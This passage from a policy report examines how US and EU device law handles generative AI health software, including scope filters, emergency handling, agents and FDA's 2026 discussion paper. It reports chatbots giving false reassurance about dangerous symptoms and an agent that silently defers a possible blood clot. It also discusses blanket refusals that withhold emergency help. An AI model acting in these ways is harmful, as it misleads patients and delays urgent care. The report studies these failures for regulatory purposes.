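Developers can also write refusals into ordinary code. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources that checks a clinician's message for certain words before the model receives it. It refuses requests for drug doses, for example, because a wrong dose for a newborn is among the most harmful things it could produce. To avoid blocking ordinary medical history, it blocks a message only if it contains both words that signal a request and words that signal a hazard, so a note that a patient received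 500 mg of an antibiotic that morning gets through.

The rule always gives the same result for the same message, even if the developer later replaces the model. A regulator can therefore test it directly, which is an advantage over a system prompt. But the rule covers only the wording its author thought of, so a misspelled or unusual request might get past it. It made no errors on 21 test messages, but only nine of those were requests it should refuse, so it could still miss a fifth of such requests in practice.

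A fixed output format limits a model's answer to certain fields or choices. A scheduling tool that can return only a date, a time and a clinic can't recommend a drug, however persuasive the user is. Some developers are building models specifically for structured output. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) describes one called JEV, which returns probabilities for a set of possible decisions. Medical testing of such models is at an early stage.

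Restricting software to a fixed form of output doesn't limit how much depends on that output. The waiting-list software described at the beginning could cause serious harm even if it produced only appointment times.

### Models that can do less

These methods all confine a model that can still do clinical work. Another approach is to change the model itself by training it to answer requests within a task and refuse everything else. Yunis, Huo and Gunasekara (2024) tested this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* and found that ordinary training on examples worked best when the examples of irrelevant requests were diverse. Such training can make refusals more reliable than a prompt does, but the model may keep the knowledge it has learned not to use.

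*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine. A classifier found medical content in the training text, down to individual words and parts of words, and this content was excluded from what the models learned. The largest models then scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The models could also learn to refuse medical questions, and did so better than models trained on the full text.

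The researchers argue that removing a capability after training is much harder than filtering the training data, because a determined user can often recover the capability. For their largest models, filtering had the same effect as cutting the computing power spent on learning medicine by a factor of more than 7,000. These models had at most 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small for a language model, but filtering became more effective as the models grew.

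Training a model with little medical knowledge comes closest to ensuring by design that it stays within a low-stakes task. A scheduling assistant that knows almost no medicine can't give sophisticated medical advice, although it could still give bad advice. The method doesn't work for an ambient scribe, which has to recognize drug names and symptoms to write an accurate note. A company that licenses someone else's general-purpose model can't use the method either, because it would have to train a new model from scratch.

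Most companies can limit the data and tools a model can access. If a scheduling assistant can open the calendar but not patients' charts, it can't look up a kidney test result. If it has no connection to the pharmacy system, it can't order a prescription. Ordinary access controls enforce these limits outside the model, so they hold even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

Restricting an assistant's access to medical records limits what it can do more than what it can say. A patient can still type a kidney test result into the chat and ask what it means. Marsfeldt and colleagues note that a chatbot's status under EU device law depends on how it uses data, not where the data came from. An assistant with access to a medical record might only display an appointment, while one without access could still advise a user on treatment.

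### The problem of emergencies

In the test of GPT-4 and Llama-3, some of the answers that broke FDA's criteria were good advice. For a likely cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considered reasonable for a bystander. In other answers, the models suggested CPR or naloxone for an opioid overdose. But some of the advice was unsuitable for the public. Both models also recommended oxygen for the cardiac arrest patient, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which only a trained person should do.

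A tool that strictly followed the criteria would have withheld the good advice along with the rest. This puts the developer of a low-stakes product in a difficult position. If an appointment assistant responds to an overdose with advice, it is doing clinical work that nobody has reviewed. If it says it can only help with appointments, it stays within its task, but someone may die as a result.

The obvious solution is a fixed message that tells the user to call an ambulance. A clinician can approve the wording in advance, and an emergency dispatcher can coach a caller through CPR better than an appointment assistant can. Where ambulances come quickly, the user loses little by being transferred to a dispatcher. The message also needn't change the product's legal status. Marsfeldt and colleagues write that general advice to consult a clinician doesn't give a chatbot a medical purpose under EU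 law.

But the software still has to determine when to show the message. Showing it in every chat would require no medical judgment, but people would soon stop reading it. Showing it only to people who seem to need it requires recognizing emergencies, which even ChatGPT Health had trouble doing. Showing it selectively also changes the legal position. In an example from Marsfeldt and colleagues, a chatbot provides general education when it explains that a drooping face and a weak arm may indicate a stroke. If its maker designs it to assess a user's reported symptoms and direct that user to emergency care, it may be performing triage, which is a medical purpose.

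A topic filter treats a question about vitamins and a description of a heart attack as equally off-topic. In the earlier example, the filter correctly blocked 19,000 clinical chats a day. If 1% of those were emergencies, 190 people a day would get a refusal when they needed an ambulance. The content of that refusal could matter more than whether the filter catches 95% or 99% of clinical chats.

In one simulation by Mittal and colleagues, a parent told the South African hearing chatbot that a child with an ear infection had developed a headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. When the parent later suggested that the infection might be wearing off, the original chatbot agreed that it could be. The corrected chatbot refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon,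 even though possible meningitis needs emergency care.

Mittal and colleagues were working on a check for the most dangerous symptoms that doesn't depend on the model. A scheduling assistant could use the same kind of check to stay within its task except when someone may be in immediate danger. The check would be a small triage tool inside an administrative product, and its developer would need to test it as one.

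## Should the rules depend on what a model can do?

US law can treat both an AI scheduling assistant and an appointment calendar from 2010 as administrative software. Unlike the calendar, the assistant needs topic filters, access controls and an emergency check, but only because its model can do clinical work. The law could instead make a product's legal status depend partly on what its model can do. For example, the FDA could review any health product whose model can diagnose patients above some level of accuracy, whatever the product is for.

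Capability already matters once a product is a device, so the dispute is about which products count as devices in the first place. On that question, FDA still thinks in terms of purpose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's August discussion paper, notes that FDA doesn't regulate a technology as a device merely because it includes AI. The discussion paper explores a risk framework based on how far a function directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do, not on how capable the model is.

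### The case for ignoring capability

A company knows what its product is for before it writes any code, so it can ask a lawyer whether a sleep coach is a medical device and plan around the answer. Under a rule based on capability, the company would first have to choose a model and test it, and the answer could change with the next test.

Rules based on purpose also apply equally to simple and complex software. Suppose one company sells patients a spreadsheet that calculates insulin doses, and another sells them a language model that does the same. Both direct treatment, and a misplaced decimal point in the spreadsheet's formula could kill someone just as a wrong answer from the model could. A rule based only on advanced capability would cover the model but not the spreadsheet.

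More capable models can also be safer. In the test on breathing problems described earlier, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk cases less often than Grok 4.1 did. If rules became stricter as models improved, a company that chose the safer model could face a heavier burden, and some companies would choose a worse model to avoid it.

Capability thresholds go out of date quickly. Congress wrote the software exclusions in 2016. If it had instead exempted all software that couldn't pass a medical licensing exam, the rule would have seemed sensible for several years. Today, a bakery's ordering chatbot would not be exempt if it ran on a good general-purpose model, because the model could pass the exam.

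A regulator would also have to decide which ability to measure. In the Oxford-led trial, language models tested alone did far better than people using them did. Either result could count as the product's ability. If the product has a stated purpose, the regulator at least knows what to test. Freyer and colleagues point out that benchmarks are easier to develop for a narrow set of clinical tasks, because it is clearer which measures of performance matter.

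Finally, this is how the law treats most ordinary tools. A phone's flashlight can show whether someone's pupils react to light, but its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. If someone misuses a tool, the law usually deals with the misuse. The comparison is imperfect, since governments do regulate some products, such as explosives, for what they can do. Also, unlike a flashlight, an AI model can interpret the pupils' reaction for its user.

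### Better models may attract more medical questions

A wellness label becomes less accurate if people increasingly use the product for medical advice, and a better model gives them more reason to. Someone who asks a fitness app about a rash may come back with chest pain if the answer was good, but probably won't ask again if it was useless. Over the years, the product could turn into a symptom checker without the maker changing its label or marketing.

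This is plausible, but many people also use products that are bad at medicine. Freyer and colleagues reported that the blood-pressure app with an "AI Doctor" had an estimated five million downloads and an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 in June 2024. When they told it that they had just taken a long flight and had chest pain, nausea, anxiety and shortness of breath, it suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. These symptoms can indicate a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that needs emergency care. Use may depend more on how capable a product seems than on how capable it is. If so, a label can become inaccurate even if the model doesn't improve.

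Defenders of the current rules can reply that a better model gives better answers. If people ask three times as many clinical questions, total harm still falls as long as the rate of harmful answers drops by more than two-thirds. This assumes the new questions are no more serious than the old ones, which is doubtful if people trust the product more.

Another reply is that regulators don't have to rely on a product's label. FDA used evidence of actual use against WHOOP. European device law goes further by requiring manufacturers to consider misuse in advance. As Onitiu and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer first defines the product's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies hazards, estimates how likely and severe the harm from each would be, and adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer must watch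 for new hazards, including those from off-label use.

Onitiu and colleagues argue that this sequence fails for language models, even those specialized for medicine. Every later step depends on the first, which depends on knowing what people will ask. In their hypothetical lung cancer tool, a doctor's wording can change which disease the tool looks for, and an omission from the patient's notes can lead it to the wrong conclusion. They also imagine reviewers catching the tool inventing symptoms and wrongly diagnosing empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. A manufacturer that started from "helps detect lung cancer" could easily leave that hazard off its list, because the hazard comes from the model's ability to discuss lung diseases in general.

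A manufacturer doesn't necessarily have to list every disease. "The user asks about a condition we didn't test" is a foreseeable hazard that covers both the abscess and the empyema. But the manufacturer still has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, which depends on the condition and how well the model recognizes it. So in the European process, a model's capability affects the risk estimate but not whether the product is a device.

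The larger problem is that these duties apply only to devices. Device law doesn't require the maker of a sleep coach to list foreseeable misuse, even if half the product's users ask about chest pain.

### A new model under an old label

Many companies build products on a general-purpose model that they access over the internet, so the model can change overnight while the product keeps its name, screens and label. According to Hall Render, FDA also recognizes in its discussion paper that a generative product can change through updates to its instructions, filters, search methods or the software that coordinates its steps.

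Replacing the model can make a large difference. The South African hearing chatbot at first kept to its scope more reliably on ChatGPT than on MedGemma. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and Microsoft's own software added to it, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026).

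Consumer products will get such upgrades too. According to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, the company is building a health care model with the Mayo Clinic and expects to use it to enhance Copilot Health. Better answers would benefit users, and the upgrade wouldn't by itself change the product's intended use.

An upgrade can improve accuracy and still produce more wrong answers. In this invented example, an administrative assistant receives 1,000 clinical questions that it is supposed to refuse:

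| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 950 | 600 |
| Answered correctly | 40 | 380 |
| Answered wrongly | 10 | 20 |

The old model is wrong in 20% of its answers and the new one in only 5%. But the new model refuses less often, so it gives 20 wrong answers instead of 10, along with 340 more correct ones. Whether patients are better off depends on how much harm the extra mistakes do and what people would have done after a refusal. The company might not know about these changes, especially if it tested the new model only on scheduling.

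One argument against basing the rules on capability is that companies update ordinary software all the time, and nobody reclassifies a calendar after each update. A company can also negotiate for advance notice of changes to a model, or keep using a fixed version until it has tested the next one. A capability rule might even make things worse. If a stronger model could turn an administrative product into a medical device, the product's maker would have a reason to stay with an old model that makes more mistakes.

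FDA has a partial solution for devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes certain changes in advance and can then make them without a new submission. Hall Render points out that changes to generative products may be hard to specify in advance, since a device maker may not know how the model's developer will change the model. Products outside device law don't need such a plan.

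This objection shows that an unchanged label is weak evidence that a product's behavior hasn't changed. But the natural remedy is to retest the product when its model changes. A capability threshold would do this less directly, and it would miss a new model that was equally capable but worse at refusing.

### One flaw in many products

Regulators who sort software by task look at one product at a time, so they can overlook what the products have in common. Six of the 16 health applications that Freyer and colleagues listed came from the GPT Store, where people publish customized versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The blood-pressure app also ran on an OpenAI model. A weakness in OpenAI's models could affect all seven products, even though one interprets blood tests for patients and another offers decision support to professionals.

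The danger of products sharing a model is that they may miss the same emergencies, so one product can't catch what another misses. Sharing a model doesn't necessarily increase the average number of mistakes. If ten products each miss 1% of emergencies, the total is the same whether they miss the same ones or different ones.

Suppose a patient with an unusual headache asks a wellness app about it, then messages a clinic that uses an AI administrative assistant to sort its mail, and then sees a doctor who consults decision support software. Each product misses this kind of headache 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in one in 1,000 cases. If they run on the same model and always miss the same cases, that rises to one in ten. The true figure would probably be somewhere in between, because the products have different instructions and receive different information.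 The doctor could also notice the problem without any software.

A good reply to this objection is that a developer can fix a shared flaw everywhere at once. A widely used model also has more people looking for its mistakes. Ten separate models would have ten different sets of flaws, and some of their developers would be small companies without the money to find them.

But somebody has to notice the flaw and tell the developer. Companies whose products aren't devices don't have to report to FDA when something goes wrong, so seven companies could each see one strange incident and nobody would connect the incidents. Hall Render notes that device makers may not know much about the model either. FDA has asked whether model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models, but its reviewers would use these files only when assessing devices.

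This is a stronger argument for overseeing models directly than for reclassifying the products built on them. If FDA reviewed all seven products separately, it might examine the same model seven times, and it still couldn't fix the model.

### Agents that join administrative tasks

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. In its discussion paper, FDA acknowledges that agents for care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach or workflow support may fall outside its authority over devices, according to Hall Render. Clinics would most like to hand over these kinds of tasks, and an agent could do all of them for the same patient.

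Suppose a patient writes to a clinic a week after a knee replacement, "My calf is swollen and sore. When should I come in?" A swollen calf after surgery can be a sign of a blood clot. The clinic's agent handles the message in four steps:

| Type of task | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Records the message as "soreness after knee replacement" |
| Workflow | Puts it with the routine requests |
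| Scheduling | Books the first routine opening, nine days away |
| Patient outreach | Confirms the appointment and closes the message |

The agent never names a disease or recommends a treatment, and each step looks administrative, but together the steps amount to a decision that a possible blood clot can wait nine days.

When a clinic uses separate programs for these tasks, a staff member usually enters the output of one into the next. A nurse who does this might see the word "calf" and call the patient. If one agent does everything, staff lose those chances to catch a mistake. If each of the four steps is correct 98% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody checks in between, all four will be correct only about 92% of the time.

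It isn't clear how FDA would classify this agent. The discussion paper suggests that an agent's function may meet the device definition if it controls another device or takes clinically significant action. Postponing care for a possible blood clot seems clinically significant. The maker could respond that Congress excluded appointment schedules by name, and that the law applies to each software function separately. FDA might then argue that the four steps make up one function, triage.

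Agents that openly do clinical work are easier to classify. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares the agent MIRA with ten physicians, using hospital records covering diagnoses, tests, procedures and medication. A company that sold such an agent to manage patients' care would have little chance of getting it classified as administrative.

Clinics could reasonably say that they have always worked like this. A receptionist could also book the patient for next week, and FDA doesn't regulate receptionists. An agent might do better, because it can read every message immediately at any hour. The clinic could also restore one of the missing checks by requiring a nurse to see any message that mentions a symptom before the agent books an appointment.

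Still, this is probably the most damaging of the four objections to task scoping. The agent can cause serious harm even when it stays within its assigned tasks, those tasks are described accurately, and neither the patient nor the clinic misuses it. But capability isn't the main problem here either, since a weaker agent would presumably make the same mistake more often. The flaw in the law would be that it classifies each step separately and never considers the result. Regulators could assess the whole sequence without considering how capable the model is.

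### What restriction withholds

Regulation can also harm patients by keeping them from software that is better than the care they would otherwise get. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that makes this risk harder to dismiss.

MAI-DxO uses a language model to simulate a panel of clinical experts who work on a case together. It asks about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and updates its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes a test in which the AI and physicians both began with limited information about a patient and could request more. One AI system answered their requests from the original records, and another compared their final diagnoses with the documented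 ones.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% |

The emergency results are more relevant to ordinary care. A low score on the journal's cases doesn't reflect badly on a family doctor, who would normally send such a patient to a specialist. But 33 more correct diagnoses per 100 emergency patients would be an enormous improvement if the result held in real hospitals. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a version designed to save money got 81% of the hard cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

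There are several reasons why the improvement might not carry over:

- The comparison didn't include specialists or teams of doctors, who usually handle the hardest cases.
- Software answered the questions using written records. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out symptoms, which is much of what went wrong in the Oxford-led trial.
- The journal publishes cases because they are difficult, so they can't show how often the system would find a disease in someone who is well.
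- A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment, and the study didn't measure patients' outcomes.

Microsoft plans to address some of this in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients there will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. EconoTimes reports that the company gave no start date.

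Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess also compared physicians with o1, an older OpenAI model, on real emergency cases (Angelo, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, 2026). The model's diagnosis was right or close to right in 67% of cases, against 55% for the physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). This gap is much smaller than the one in Microsoft's study, though the two studies used different models and methods. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026), a summary for clinicians, suggests treating such models as an addition to a doctor's judgment until researchers have tested them prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive.

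Device law allows a system like MAI-DxO but requires the maker to provide evidence first. This requirement delays products, adds expense and leads companies not to build some of them. Suppose a hospital system sees 100,000 emergency patients a year. If the software would raise the share of correct diagnoses by five percentage points, a two-year delay would mean 10,000 more wrong diagnoses, and if it would lower the share by the same amount, the delay would prevent 10,000. The simulation makes the first possibility more likely, but only a study with real patients can show whether the software would help.

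The harm from restricting AI also depends on what care people can get. Dominic King, who leads health work at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in medical care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply, according to Сизов. King's employer would benefit from filling that gap, but the point is reasonable. For someone who can't see a doctor for three months, the alternative to the software is three months without a doctor, rather than a physician who is right 47% of the time. That person also has no clinician to catch the software's mistakes, so both the potential benefit and the danger are greatest where care is scarce.

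It isn't clear whether a rule based on capability should be stricter or more lenient with a system like MAI-DxO. A regulator could require a review because the system can diagnose disease, or approve it sooner because it does so well. Current law does neither when deciding whether a product is a device.

A company that sells a diagnostic system to patients has to put it through review, but it can offer an equally capable model to millions of people without review if it presents the model as a general chatbot and says that it isn't for diagnosis. The current rules may therefore delay a system that someone has tested for diagnosis while an untested one remains widely available.

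## What could replace or supplement sorting software by task?

In a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, FDA explores other ways to judge generative AI products, based on how independently they act and how much harm they could do, and asks the public 26 questions. FDA stressed that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out these ideas. More far-reaching proposals include approving companies instead of products and licensing AI systems the way states license doctors. Some states have already made their own rules.

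### FDA's two axes

FDA suggested placing each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. At the low end, it gives non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score. Next, it gives information that directs someone to act, then takes action under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts with full autonomy. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, includes these examples from the paper:

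| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain, or how to adjust a daily insulin dose |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

An output can direct someone without sounding like an instruction. According to Hall Render, FDA thinks an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should." Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain, "Most people with your history and symptoms can safely wait until Monday. Talk to your doctor if you're concerned," he will probably wait. FDA's January wellness policy depends much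 more on wording.

FDA is also considering whether a function is riskier when patients use it, because they may be less able to judge an answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The same could apply to a general practitioner using a tool meant for specialists. A long conversation might start with general information and end with instructions, so FDA would assess how conversations are likely to develop. It would also count unnecessary referrals as a harm, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency room would not score well.

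Two of the earlier examples show how different the results could be. The guideline assistant gives a doctor three options for a patient's high blood pressure. It belongs near the low end of the first axis because it informs a professional who can check the answer, and around the middle of the second because a poor choice of drug would usually do its damage slowly. The clinic's agent booked a patient with a swollen calf for an appointment nine days later. It belongs near the high end of both axes because it acted with no supervision and a swollen calf can be a sign of a blood clot, which can be fatal if untreated.

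Device law treats these products in almost the opposite way. The guideline assistant must meet four criteria to avoid regulation, while the agent's maker can argue that Congress excluded appointment scheduling by name. With the axes, regulators would not have to assume they can sort tasks by their stakes in advance, because potential harm is one of the things the axes measure. But FDA would apply them only to functions that are already devices, so it might never use them to assess the agent.

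The largest gap in FDA's discussion paper is its scope. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA acknowledged some or all of the generative tools spreading through health care may fall outside the paper's focus, but didn't explain which ones. FDA also didn't specify how much evidence it would want at each position on the axes, or how the positions relate to the three device classes. Answers could take years. FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and important guidance came years after that.

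### Testing software like a doctor

For products that do need review, FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, similar to how medical schools assess students. Schools can't test students on every patient they might meet, so they test a range of knowledge and skills and then supervise students in practice. Generative products likewise have too many possible inputs to test them all.

The process would begin with benchmarking, meaning standardized tests away from patients. FDA listed ten abilities that a test might cover, depending on the product. These are some of them, as Innolitics describes them:

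| Ability | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Whether the product gets the user to care in time and resists giving false reassurance |
| Staying within scope | Whether it drifts in long conversations or gives in to manipulation, and whether it refuses too much |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions or settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Handling quantities | Whether it adjusts doses for weight and kidney function and notices implausible values |
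| Acting as an agent | Whether it notices errors in its tools and stops for human approval before irreversible steps |

Many of the chatbots in the tests described earlier would have done badly on this list, especially at avoiding false reassurance and asking follow-up questions.

FDA would test the finished product, not just the model inside it. That matters because some of the worst failures of the WhatsApp chatbots came from the surrounding software. Whoever scores the answers, whether a person or a language model, would have to be independent of the product's maker and the developer of the product's model.

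The next step is clinical confirmation. The simplest method is to run the product on old patient records. The maker could also run it in a working clinic without showing anyone its outputs (a shadow deployment), have it talk to actors playing patients, or have clinicians judge its answers on real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which FDA wouldn't require for every product.

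FDA also has to decide what counts as a passing score. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's suggestion that a product might have to match the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice," which are very different standards. MAI-DxO easily beat generalist physicians in Microsoft's simulations, but nobody compared it with specialists. For a product that doctors use, FDA suggested evaluating the doctor and software together, which would account for doctors who accept bad advice or ignore good advice.

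Rare errors are the hardest to test for. If a product makes no dangerous errors in *n* independent test cases, a standard approximation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible (with 95% confidence):

maximum plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

It takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error to be confident that the rate of such errors is below one in 1,000. Those cases also have to resemble what real users will enter. Public benchmarks may not resemble real use, and their questions may have been in the model's training data.

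Competency testing would help most with checking the assumption that a product stays within its task. At present, the maker of a low-stakes product mostly has to state what the task is. With competency testing, a device maker would also have to show that its product keeps to that task without refusing so often that it becomes useless. This would require a large testing program, which big companies could afford more easily. FDA has considered letting independent organizations run parts of the assessment and maintain shared datasets, which would spread some of the cost.

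### Monitoring after release

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterward. The maker could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The same benchmarks could show whether a model update had made the product worse.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade and has lobbied for it since 2024. It argues that a study before release examines one version of a product in one population, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the version people are using. Innolitics has a financial interest here, because it sells the engineering work that such monitoring would require, but it's right that testing an older version reveals little about a model that has since changed.

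However, patients would be exposed to the errors while the company looked for them. Suppose a product has 100,000 conversations a month, and one in 1,000 contains dangerous advice. If clinicians review a random 1%, they will see about one of the 100 dangerous conversations each month. They would find more by reviewing conversations that mention worrying symptoms, but only if the software that selects those conversations recognizes the symptoms.

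Monitoring would support the premise that someone catches errors in time, but it mostly protects later patients from errors that have already reached earlier ones. Lenz (2026) concluded in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the ideas for testing before release appear to fit existing processes, while those for monitoring afterward may require new authority for FDA. She added that FDA has said it might accept data collected after release to resolve remaining questions about a device, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

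For devices built on another company's model, FDA has suggested a voluntary master file. The model developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's training data, known failures, safeguards and update plans, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the developer to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The company may not want to share its recipe with drug makers, but FDA needs it to assess the drugs.

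A capsule maker earns money by selling capsules to drug companies, but medical devices are probably a tiny part of a large AI developer's business. FDA acknowledged that developers may have little incentive to disclose anything. Even a complete file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) published its news report *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

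One of the most detailed industry responses is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber drew on feedback from the device makers, health systems and foundation model developers it represents. It supported using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but didn't want them to determine the product's legal class. It also wanted FDA to decide first whether each function is a device, and to clarify that using generative AI doesn't settle that question.

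The Chamber worried that a grid would create sharp boundaries, where small differences in how a product is described lead to very different burdens, and that companies would design around those boundaries instead of reducing risk. This concern is fair, but current law already has the same problem. Removing "in the next 24 hours" from a prediction can take a product out of FDA's oversight. The Chamber proposed that FDA publish objective criteria with worked examples.

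It also objected to testing for general "competency," and preferred testing the specific tasks a product is supposed to do and identifying where the product is and isn't reliable. The two approaches may not differ much in practice for a narrow product, but they differ more for a chatbot that accepts any question, because a company that tests only the intended tasks will learn little about other tasks.

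*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The experiments with wrong advice support this position, since doctors often failed to catch the errors. But the position is hard to reconcile with the exemption for decision support, which depends on the doctor checking the advice. The AMA, which represents physicians, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

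Patients' positions are clearest in the responses to an earlier request for comments on how to monitor the performance of AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after a product's release, medical groups thought manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules. The American Hospital Association asked FDA to update its system for reporting adverse events, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Another commenter in that report favored mandatory studies for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for "lower-risk administrative applications." This assumes that administrative software is low-risk, which nH Predict and the cost-prediction algorithm call into question.

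The disagreement over FDA's powers also predates the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device industry group AdvaMed thought FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its review pathways.

### Looking beyond the maker's claims

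FDA could cover more products without a new framework by interpreting intended use more broadly. Its regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, already lets the agency consider a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, along with what the maker says. FDA relied on this kind of evidence against WHOOP.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a Petrie-Flom Center article by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile of Harvard, applies this reasoning to ChatGPT Health. A product falls under device law if even one of its functions has a medical purpose. OpenAI disclaims diagnosis and treatment, but it knows that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI hasn't built guardrails to stop them from seeking a diagnosis, that is a design choice that makes diagnosis part of the product's intended use. They conclude that ChatGPT Health is already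 a device and that the FDA should be obligated to act.

One objection to this argument is that knowing how customers use a product isn't the same as intending that use. Under the regulation, a maker's knowledge that health care providers use its authorized or exempt device for an unapproved purpose is not enough by itself to establish intent. OpenAI can't rely on that rule directly, because ChatGPT Health isn't an authorized device and most of its users aren't health care providers. But it would be odd to treat knowledge alone as conclusive evidence of OpenAI's intent when it is weak evidence of a device company's.

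The argument about missing guardrails may also cover too many products, since neither search engines nor ordinary chatbots stop people from looking up their symptoms. Martin and Peile partly answer this by noting that ChatGPT Health tailors its responses to medical records the user uploads, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a search engine. Their answer also suggests that the features OpenAI deliberately built are better evidence of intent than the guardrails it left out.

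One of those features is the chatbot's advice on how urgently to seek care. Training a chatbot to recognize emergencies makes it safer, but it is also evidence that the company expects the chatbot to do triage. This gives companies a reason to skip the training, since they could then more easily claim that their products had nothing to do with medicine. FDA could avoid penalizing safety work by promising not to count emergency warnings as evidence of intent, but it would then have to distinguish those warnings from ordinary triage.

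Even if Martin and Peile are right about the law, FDA might not enforce it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. FDA could leave ChatGPT Health alone, as it did with WHOOP's modified feature.

If regulators judged products by their actual use, task scoping would depend less on users staying within the task, because a product's legal status could change when they didn't. But that status would be harder to predict. A company could become a device maker because of what its customers type, and nobody has established how many customers that would take. Regulators might disagree about whether the symptom questions in the Copilot study were incidental or the product's main use.

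### Authorizing software for general decision support

The FDA usually authorizes software for a specific use. It could instead authorize a general-purpose model for "general decision support," which would let clinicians ask it about any disease. OpenEvidence would be an obvious candidate.

The product's legal task would be as broad as what it does, so it would no longer have to stay within a narrow one. This would avoid the problem of device-like advice that Weissman and colleagues found. It would also give doctors a reason to use a tested product instead of pasting a patient's case into a consumer chatbot.

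Testing each condition separately would require a lot of evidence. If FDA required 3,000 test cases without a dangerous error for each of 50 serious conditions, the maker would need 150,000 cases. A single average across all conditions would require fewer cases, but it could hide a serious weakness, such as ChatGPT Health's trouble with asthma. FDA could compromise by requiring a good average and a minimum score on the most dangerous conditions.

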